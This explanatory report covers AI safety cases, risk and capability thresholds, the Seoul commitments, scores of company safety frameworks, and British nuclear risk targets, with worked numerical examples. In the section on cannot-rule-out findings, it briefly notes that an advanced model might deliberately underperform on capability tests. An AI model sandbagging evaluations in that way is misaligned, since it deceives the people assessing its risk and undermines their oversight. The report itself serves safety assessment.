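# Using safety cases to test whether AI risk thresholds have been breached

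## What thresholds and safety cases are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. In several industries, including nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must accept a company's safety case before the company may build or operate a facility. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

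Since 2024, researchers, governments and developers have taken up safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They want to know whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone is willing to accept. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced, alongside a safety review before a model may advance to the next stage.

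### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk threshold limits that combination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit specifies both the kind of harm and its maximum rate, and it applies whatever the design of the aircraft.

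A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer requires further safeguards. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes a threshold called Critical for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording. A model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

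That wording leaves out how many attacks would follow and how much damage they would do. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. The danger from a model also depends on how many malicious people want to use it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Developers use capability anyway because they can measure it far more reliably than they can estimate harm.

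The gap matters when comparing companies. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold in terms of additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach High, the level below Critical in OpenAI's framework, without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only partial credit because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. A reader who learns that a model has reached Critical still does not know how likely such harm is.

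A threshold is breached when it is crossed, and the consequences depend on the kind of threshold. Crossing a capability threshold usually calls for safeguards. Exceeding a risk threshold means that the residual risk, which remains with safeguards in place, is intolerable. In the simplest version of the rule, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, the company must then add safeguards and estimate the risk again, and it may not proceed until the estimate falls below the threshold.

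OpenAI's announcement about its model Astra on 1 September 2026 shows the difference. In *Path to Astra*, the company judged that the model met the Critical cyber threshold and required stronger safeguards. This was a finding about a capability threshold. OpenAI did not declare the risk of releasing Astra intolerable, and it then planned a release with those safeguards.

### The four parts of a safety case

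In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. They illustrate these parts with a sketch for an imaginary AI model, meant only to show what a safety case might look like. They do not claim that a real case built this way would be sound.

The objective is the requirement the developer tries to show has been met, and it is often a threshold. In the sketch, the system must not pose unacceptable risk in its deployment setting. Risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 10<sup>-7</sup>, or one such event in ten million years of operation. Objectives can also be comparative. For example, makers of self-driving cars commonly argue that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Buhl and colleagues expected early AI cases to use capability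 thresholds as stand-in objectives and later ones to move towards direct measures of risk.

The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims which, if all true, imply that the developer has met it. The sketch relies on the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. To support this, the developer defines a series of red lines, each a dangerous ability, and argues that the model crosses none of them. The difficult step, at the top of the argument, is explaining why a model that crosses no red line also meets the objective. The red lines concern abilities, while the objective is a yearly probability, and no test lasting weeks could observe a rate of one in ten million years.

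The evidence consists of observable facts that support the claims. In the sketch it includes:

- a report on how the developer identified the risks;
- the results of consulting experts on where the red lines should lie;
- an evaluation report with its methods, results and test scripts;
- a report by external red-teamers, people whom the developer asks to attack the system or look for ways to misuse it;
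- a forecast of how much the model's abilities could grow after release.

The scope specifies the system version, setting, period and assumptions for which the case holds. The imaginary model has a trillion parameters, and anyone with a free online account can use it. An AI assistant flags suspected violations of the usage policy to staff. The developer also includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new case. A conclusion about this model with this kind of access does not apply to a successor, or to the same model after the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

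### How a safety case differs from test results and from a safety framework

Test results record what a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions. They do not establish whether the tasks were the right ones, whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether a low score means a low risk in the world. According to Buhl and colleagues, a developer making a safety case must explain why its information gives sufficient assurance; collecting relevant information or completing a checklist of good practice is not enough. The UK Ministry of Defence standard quoted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" backed by a body of evidence.

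Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that much of the AI literature falls short of this standard. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. In their view, AI researchers too often treat a model as safe because the developer looked for problems just before release and found none. This criticism applies more to work that considers only deployment decisions than to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the safety case when they plan a training run and to keep updating it after release. But any case that consists mainly of failed attempts to find problems does have this weakness.

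A safety framework is a company-wide policy in which the developer sets thresholds and commits to certain steps when a model reaches them. A safety case concerns one system in one setting. The two can overlap, since a developer may base its case on the claim that the model has crossed none of the framework's capability thresholds, or that the developer has put the promised safeguards in place. Buhl and colleagues say the case must also justify the framework, because a company could follow its own policy even if that policy is too lax. For example, the case could give reasons why models below the framework's thresholds are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

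### How the test works

The developer claims that the risk is below the threshold. The reviewer, who may be an internal team, an outside auditor or a regulator, presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has supported its claim. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a shift of burden, because developers have to prove safety in advance instead of someone having to identify failures afterwards.

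The reviewer can find the claim supported only if the smaller claims imply the objective and the evidence supports them. A supported claim is not proven, and how much confidence it deserves is a further judgement. Buhl and colleagues note that developers can rarely demonstrate such claims with certainty, and that a defeater may undermine a good reason to believe one. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim or the inference from its evidence. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

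A second possibility is that someone shows a breach. For a capability threshold this can be straightforward. As Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, observe, a developer can establish that a model has a dangerous ability by having it perform a range of suitable tasks. For a risk threshold, somebody has to produce an estimate of harm that exceeds the limit. Anterola and colleagues set out what this involves for cyberattacks. For each route of attack they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*), the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). They do so once with the AI model and once without it, take the difference, and add up the routes:

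added harm per year = Σ (*N*<sub>AI</sub> × *P*<sub>AI</sub> × *h*<sub>AI</sub> − *N*<sub>0</sub> × *P*<sub>0</sub> × *h*<sub>0</sub>)

The formula is simple, but the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their parameter values as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. The range of an estimate built from such inputs can easily include the threshold, and the estimate then doesn't show whether the threshold has been breached.

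That is the third result, a cannot-rule-out finding, in which the evidence shows neither that the model has crossed the threshold nor that it has not. It arises with capability thresholds too, because it is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model that fails a task might succeed with a better prompt, further training on examples, or better software around it. Clymer and colleagues add that a more advanced model might deliberately underperform. They recommend that developers also test easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even those, there is a margin of safety, so a moderate improvement would not overturn the conclusion. Without that margin, it may not yet be possible to tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI was in this position with Astra on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it found that the model had reached Critical.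 In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company reported only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

### Why a failed safety case does not prove a breach

A safety case fails when the reviewer finds that its argument does not hold up. Perhaps the red team had too little time, the developer tested an earlier version of the model, or nobody justified a red line. These are faults in the case, and the model itself may be dangerous or harmless. Buhl and colleagues allow that, in theory, people could have good reason to think a system safe when nobody can write an adequate case for it, but they find this hard to imagine in practice.

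The same holds when a safety case fails because the model turns out to have the dangerous ability. If the imaginary model in the sketch crosses one of its red lines, the argument from lack of ability fails, and if that red line was a capability threshold, the developer has breached it. The yearly probability of a thousand deaths might still be below 10<sup>-7</sup>, because safeguards block the ability or because few people could use it, but the developer would need a different argument to show this.

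If a system is presumed unsafe, a failed safety case and a proven breach of a risk threshold both stop deployment for the time being. After a failed case, better tests may be enough to settle whether the threshold has been breached, but after a proven breach, the developer has to reduce the risk.

Because a weak safety case gives little information about actual danger, Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators also review a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the risk case was originally meant to replace the safety case rather than accompany it, and that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. This is a fair complaint about how the proposal borrows from other industries, but someone still needs to search for evidence of a breach. AISI also wants safety cases to draw on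 searches for evidence that a system is unsafe.

### Types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four types. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause the harm, but restrictions and monitoring prevent it. Safeguard arguments about misuse are of this type, for instance that refusals and account monitoring keep the risk acceptable. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument is that a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the types in this order as models became more powerful. AISI considered arguments from capability tests sufficient for the models of 2024, at least for severe risks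 such as irreversible loss of human control. For Astra and cyberattacks, OpenAI's finding of September 2026 rules out an inability argument at the Critical level, so a case for releasing the model has to rest on one of the other types.

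## How the Seoul commitments separate setting a threshold from testing it

A developer can only test a model against a threshold that somebody has already set. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised both to set thresholds for severe risks and to assess whether their models had breached them. The British and South Korean governments announced these voluntary commitments, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

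### What the companies promised

AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, includes the full text of the Seoul commitments. The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the second covers both setting a threshold and testing whether it has been breached.

Each company must set the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It should do this with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements that this government has joined. The company should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. According to the UK government, companies were to take this input before publishing their safety frameworks, which were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

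To test a threshold, each company must assess whether a model has breached it and monitor how close the model is to doing so. The assessment takes place before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred, which rules out a threshold too vague for any evidence to show a breach.

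If a model's risk meets or exceeds a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do this, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

The companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment context. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy studied for the original version, published in August 2024, used capability thresholds. The Seoul commitments concern residual risk, however, so a company that finds its model above a capability threshold still has to work out whether that risk is tolerable.

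The commitments treat setting a threshold and testing it as separate tasks, but they give both to the same company. Outsiders can contribute to either, but the words "as appropriate" let the company decide how far to involve them. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because the harm would fall on people outside the company and regulators have more legitimacy to decide how much of it is acceptable. Governments took a step in this direction at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

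### How to choose a risk threshold

Evidence can show how likely a harm is, but how much of it people should accept is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues list several such judgements that go into a threshold: how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. They point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they decide to release a model.

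Regulators in other industries have sometimes based limits on the risks that people accept in common activities such as driving, but more often they have copied them from another industry or country. Many have arrived at the same figure for the death of a single person, one in a million per year, but their figures for disasters differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-11</sup>. British regulators set the threshold for unacceptable risk at 10<sup>-4</sup> for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss agency set it at 10<sup>-9</sup> for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. An AI developer that borrows a limit therefore has many to choose from, and it should explain why the industry it borrows from is a good comparison.

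A few regulators have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators calculated how much benefit to society should accompany the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good accident statistics, and used company revenue as the measure of benefit. The same method would work poorly for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

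Regulators can account for the cost of safeguards in two ways. They can set a more lenient limit where risk is expensive to reduce. Or they can set an upper limit that applies whatever the cost, and a lower one above which the company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Uncertainty is a reason for stricter limits, especially when the harm is irreversible. Some regulators also tighten limits more than in proportion to the number of deaths. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, for example, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

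A risk limit means little until the regulator or company decides which harms count towards it. American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. An AI company that sets a limit for each route to catastrophe likewise needs lower numbers than one that sets a single limit for all routes. The period the limit covers also matters. Twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning, but a group using a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years.

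Finally, a threshold can limit absolute risk or marginal risk. For cyberattacks, which criminals carry out with or without AI, an absolute threshold limits the total risk, while a marginal threshold limits only the increase that the model causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the marginal version where AI worsens an existing danger. They advise stating the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

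The difficulty with marginal risk is choosing the baseline. If the baseline includes AI systems already in use, each new model may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. If companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

### Working back from a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A capability threshold chosen on its own may allow too much risk or too little. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed in June 2024 that risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds. In their proposal, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards.

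The following example shows the arithmetic. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a company worries that a model could help people carry out an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and suppose that:

- the company accepts an added probability of one such attack of 1 in 10,000 per year (*R* = 10<sup>-4</sup>);
- 50 groups in the world want to carry one out (*N* = 50);
- each group makes an attempt every five years on average (*a* = 0.2 per year);
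- without the model, 1 attempt in 20,000 succeeds.

The groups together make 50 × 0.2 = 10 attempts a year. Let *u* be the uplift, which here means the increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds. The model then adds about *N* × *a* × *u* successful attacks per year. When the numbers are this small, that is almost the same as the added probability of at least one attack. The greatest uplift the company can tolerate is therefore:

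*u*<sub>max</sub> = *R* / (*N* × *a*) = 10<sup>-4</sup> / 10 = 10<sup>-5</sup>

The model may raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000 per attempt, from 5 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. With 500 groups instead of 50, the tolerable uplift would be ten times smaller, so an error in counting the groups has the same effect as an error in choosing the accepted risk.

The example also shows why the choice between absolute and marginal risk matters. Without any AI, ten attempts a year with a success rate of 1 in 20,000 already produce a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to total risk, this baseline risk would exceed it before the company released anything.

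The calculation assumes that the model does not encourage more people to try. If its release raised the number of attempts from 10 to 12 a year, the two extra attempts would add 2 × 1/20,000 = 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, which would use up the whole allowance even if the model did not help any attacker.

Safeguards, by contrast, raise the limit on uplift for the same accepted risk. If they deny the model's help in nine attempts out of ten, the company can tolerate ten times as much uplift, or 1 in 10,000, in the attempts that do get help. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished between enabling-capability thresholds and acceptable-deployment thresholds. In the example, the limit on the unprotected model's uplift would be an enabling-capability threshold, and the limit on the risk that remains after safeguards would be an acceptable-deployment threshold.

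Nobody can observe an uplift of 1 in 100,000 directly, because that would take millions of real attempts, so the company still has to turn it into something it can test. It could identify a stage at which most groups fail and test whether the model gets novices past it. Experts would have to judge how much help at that stage corresponds to the tolerable uplift, and this judgement is the weakest step in the derivation.

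For such reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that its risk estimate suggests is too lenient, because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits. They also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example when malicious groups have no access to the model.

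### Setting and testing compared

The two tasks call for different kinds of work:

| | Setting the threshold | Testing for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much risk is acceptable, and what level of ability would exceed it? | Is this model, in this setting, below the limit? |
| Evidence | Limits in other industries, costs and benefits, public consultation, risk models | Capability tests, red-team reports, data on safeguards, estimates of harm |
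| Responsible party | The company, with outside input, under the Seoul commitments; ideally a regulator | The developer makes the argument and a reviewer checks it |
| Timing | Before anyone knows how the model performs | Before deployment, and again as the model or its use changes |
| Possible errors | A limit so high that it permits intolerable harm, or so low that it blocks useful systems | Passing a model that is above the limit, or failing one that is below it |

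A developer can release a dangerous model because the tests missed an ability or because the limit was too high, and the two errors look alike from outside. Better tests are the remedy for the first error, but they don't fix the second, because they only confirm more precisely that the model is below the limit.

### When the safety case tests the threshold itself

Setting a threshold and testing it are less separate for capability thresholds than for risk thresholds, because a safety case that relies on a capability threshold also has to justify it. Buhl and colleagues consider this one of the core challenges of an inability argument. The evidence could include expert opinion, models of how attackers would proceed, forecasts, and experiments that compare people's performance on a task with and without the AI model. All of these methods were at an early stage when they wrote the paper.

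This requirement gives a reviewer a chance to find a badly chosen threshold. Suppose the company in the example sets its capability threshold at an uplift of 1 in 10,000, assuming that safeguards will block the model's help in nine out of ten attempts. The model tests at 8 in 100,000, so it passes. The reviewer then finds that the safeguards work in only half of attempts. The added risk is 10 × 0.5 × 8/100,000, or 4 in 10,000 per year, which is four times what the company said it would accept. A review that only compared the test score with the capability threshold would have missed that the model exceeds the risk threshold.

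The reviewer could find the error because the accepted risk stayed fixed. If the company had been free to raise it from 1 to 4 in 10,000 after seeing the result, the model would have passed, and the company could have passed any other model by raising the limit far enough. Koessler and colleagues say a main reason to set thresholds in advance is that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable. Where AI adds to an existing danger, somebody has to estimate the existing risk before setting the limit, but the limit should still be set before anyone estimates how much risk the new model adds.

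A company that cannot move the threshold still has an incentive to lower its estimate of the risk. In the example, it could report 5 hostile groups instead of 50 and so allow itself ten times as much uplift. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use a larger and more diverse group of assessors. They also suggest splitting the work, so that one assessor estimates how much the model helps with acquiring a biological agent, another how much it helps with releasing it, and so on. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to manipulate the overall estimate.

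Companies still need to be able to correct a threshold. The Seoul commitments allow them to change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Lowering a capability threshold because the safeguards turned out weaker than expected is a correction, since it brings the threshold back into line with the accepted risk, but raising the accepted risk because a finished model exceeds it is not. The distinction is less clear when a company learns something during the test that makes the old threshold look too strict. The safest course is then to complete the test against the old threshold, publish the result, and argue for the new one separately.

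### What twelve companies' frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the safety frameworks that twelve companies wrote after Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best provision from any framework on every criterion would have scored 51%. Six other companies had not published a framework despite their commitments.

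The scores measure companies' documents, not their conduct. They also depend more on whether a company made a commitment than on how good the commitment is, so a company could score well for defining capability thresholds and still set them too high. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

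Companies did poorly at setting thresholds. None stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came fairly close on severity for misuse, with a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it set no such limit for loss of control. The Seoul text called for outside input on thresholds and an explanation of how each company decided on them, but almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Companies may have consulted governments privately, but their frameworks don't show it.

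Capability thresholds were more common, though often vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on them, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining the term. OpenAI was an exception on AI that improves itself. Its threshold includes achieving a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

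Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies linked the two kinds of threshold by giving reasons to think that a model which meets the capability and safeguard thresholds stays within the accepted risk. Nine companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it gave reasons that connected its security levels to particular threats. Nine companies also scored 10% or less for monitoring conditions outside the model, such as the abilities of attackers. A company that does not monitor these conditions will not notice when a derivation like the one above is out of date.

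Commitments on testing were uneven. Anthropic received full marks for stating how often it would evaluate its models, both by time and by growth in computing power. Naver promised to evaluate every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold. Seven companies scored 10% or less, although all signatories had promised to monitor how close their models were to a breach. Commitments to halt development were weaker still. No company scored above 50% for clearly committing to halt when it could not meet its safeguard thresholds, and xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

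Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Koessler and colleagues had described this baseline problem a year earlier. According to Stelling and colleagues, however, the Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That may be true, but a threshold that loosens whenever a competitor is careless no longer limits the risk to the public.

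Some thresholds changed between versions. In one version of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped both the example and the dates. xAI's case is closer to changing a threshold while testing against it. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues do not claim that Grok 4's results led xAI to remove the thresholds, but they note that without a published explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

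Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues mention this change in a later edition of their study but still score version 2.2, so their 34% score does not apply to version 3.

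## How nuclear safety cases test risk limits, and how the Nimrod case failed

In British nuclear regulation, the regulator publishes the risk limits and the operator writes the safety case. With a few exceptions, a company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a nuclear installation in Great Britain. ONR inspectors judge safety cases with the help of its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which contain nine numerical targets for radiation doses and accidents. The targets for serious accidents combine a severity with a yearly frequency. None of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had combined the two.

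### The numerical targets

Each target has two levels. The upper one is the basic safety level (BSL), and a risk above it counts as unacceptable. The lower one is the basic safety objective (BSO), and a risk below it counts as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Some examples from the 2014 edition, with doses in millisieverts (mSv):

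| What the target limits | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Routine dose to a person off the site, per year | 1 mSv (a legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly probability that accidents at the site kill a particular person off the site | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Yearly frequency of accidents at one facility that give someone off the site 10–100 mSv | 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| The same, for more than 1,000 mSv | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> |
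| Yearly frequency of accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> |

The target for 100 or more deaths goes back to the 1990 report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. British regulators concluded from its findings that an accident killing one hundred to several hundred people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. ONR counts both immediate and eventual deaths, among people on and off the site, and expects most of them to come from very low doses to very large populations. The operator adds up these deaths over 100 years but only within the UK, which makes the limit less strict than if deaths in other countries counted.

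Only two of the BSLs are legal limits, and both concern routine doses, but ONR expects a new plant to meet every BSL. An older plant may exceed one because it was designed to earlier standards or because equipment has deteriorated. Its operator may continue running it only after showing that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors should ask for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible, and should also consider shutting the plant down. Exceeding a BSL therefore creates a strong presumption against operating, but this is less strict than the promise in the Seoul commitments not to deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold.

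### Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this as a duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The work starts with established good practice in engineering and operation, which is often enough to satisfy the law. Where good practice is unclear or doesn't fully apply, the operator has to compare costs and benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor will run for another 40 years. An extra cooling pump would prevent 2 in a million accidents per year, each of which would kill 500 people. Over the life of the reactor, the pump prevents this many deaths on average:

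40 × 500 × 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 0.04

If the operator values the prevention of one death at £2 million, the benefit is £80,000. If it treats a cost of more than ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it must install the pump unless the pump costs more than £800,000. The true figure would be higher, because operators must also count other effects on society, such as cleaning up contaminated land.

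The multiplier should rise with the risk, so an operator close to the BSL needs a much better reason to refuse a safety measure than an operator close to the BSO. ONR also does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the whole argument, or as a reason to fall short of good practice.

Operators must still make any reasonably practicable improvement when the risk is below the BSO, even though inspectors stop pressing for improvements there because their time is better spent on larger risks. Meeting the numerical targets is therefore only part of a nuclear safety case. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, a reactor design, compares the estimated risks with the targets and treats meeting the BSOs as support for the wider ALARP argument. An AI developer that only has to stay below a threshold can stop reducing risk once it gets there. Under ALARP, it would also have to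 adopt a cheap safeguard that reduced the risk further.

### Adding up the accidents

Analysts use probabilistic safety analysis to calculate accident rates that are too low to observe at a single site, such as one accident in 100,000 years, from the rates of more common events. They start with a fault, such as the loss of grid power, and trace the further failures that would turn it into a disaster. The frequency of the whole sequence is the frequency of the fault multiplied by the probability of each later failure.

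In the following example, the two levels come from ONR and all other numbers are invented. A site loses grid power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The probability that backup power also fails and the reactor core melts is 2 in 10,000. The containment building then fails in 40% of cases, and in half of those the weather spreads the release in a way that kills at least 100 people. The frequency is:

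0.05 × 0.0002 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per year

The analysts do the same for three other sequences. For each one, they also give an upper estimate, and they are 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher.

| Accident sequence | Mean, per million years | Upper estimate, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power and backup power | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Large pipe break, followed by loss of cooling | 1.0 | 3.0 |
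| Earthquake that damages several safety systems | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Fire in a fuel store elsewhere on the site | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **4.0** | **12.6** |

The BSL of 10<sup>-5</sup> per year is 10 accidents per million years, and the BSO is 0.1. The mean total of 4.0 is below the BSL and 40 times the BSO, so the risk is tolerable if the operator can show that it is ALARP. The total of the upper estimates for the same plant is 12.6, which is above the BSL and therefore unacceptable.

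None of the four sequences exceeds the BSL by itself, even on the upper estimate. An operator that compared each sequence with the limit separately would miss that together they could exceed it. This is why ONR applies the target to the total for the whole site, including facilities that have their own safety cases.

But adding upper estimates is pessimistic, because it assumes that the analysts were too optimistic about everything at once. If the errors are independent and the uncertainty follows the skewed (lognormal) distribution that analysts often assume for failure rates, the upper estimate for the total is only about 10, almost exactly at the BSL. However, the errors may well have a common cause. If several sequences depend on the same backup generators, and these fail more often than the analysts believed, all of those sequences are more frequent than estimated.

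ONR designed its risk targets for comparison with best estimates, so the official verdict in the example is "tolerable". Inspectors must still examine the uncertainty, for instance by checking how much the result changes when an assumption changes. If an estimate only just meets a target, they should take a pessimistic view of it. ONR also warns them not to get drawn into arguments over refinements that would slightly lower an estimate, since moving it just below a target does not make an unsafe plant safe. An inspector in the example could reasonably ask for more evidence on power failures, which make up almost half of the upper total, and on earthquakes, where the upper estimate is nearly four times the mean.

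A yearly figure can also hide short periods of danger. If maintenance raises the frequency of a 100-death accident to 10<sup>-4</sup> per year for one week, the average for the year rises by only about 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> and may still be well below the BSL. ONR therefore requires the operator to justify any such period separately, without relying solely on averaging or on how short the period is.

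### Who sets the targets and who checks the case

ONR took its targets from a wider British policy on tolerable risk developed by the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The operator that holds the site licence owns the safety case and can't delegate its responsibility for safety, even if contractors write much of the case. People who did not write the case then review it for the operator. ONR inspectors make their own assessment and examine a sample of the material in more depth where the risk is higher or less certain.

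The operator needs an adequate case before each new stage of a project. According to ONR's guide to safety cases, for example, there has to be confidence before construction begins that the building will perform its safety functions and that the layout doesn't rule out safe operation. At the design stage the case is mostly claims and intentions, but by the time the plant operates it needs complete arguments and evidence. Feakins and colleagues find this lifelong process missing from much of the work on AI.

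Operators must update the safety case when they modify the plant or change how they run it, when equipment ages, and when something changes in the surrounding area. Incidents at other plants, new research and better methods of analysis can also prompt an update. The licence requires periodic safety reviews, usually every ten years, in which the operator checks whether the whole case will remain adequate for at least the next ten. AI developers need far shorter intervals because their models change much faster.

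The targets are also open to revision. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable, on the grounds that the existing culture was too conservative. In March 2026, the government told Parliament that it would convene an independent expert panel on the subject. ONR published a draft of its new principles in July, before the panel had reported.

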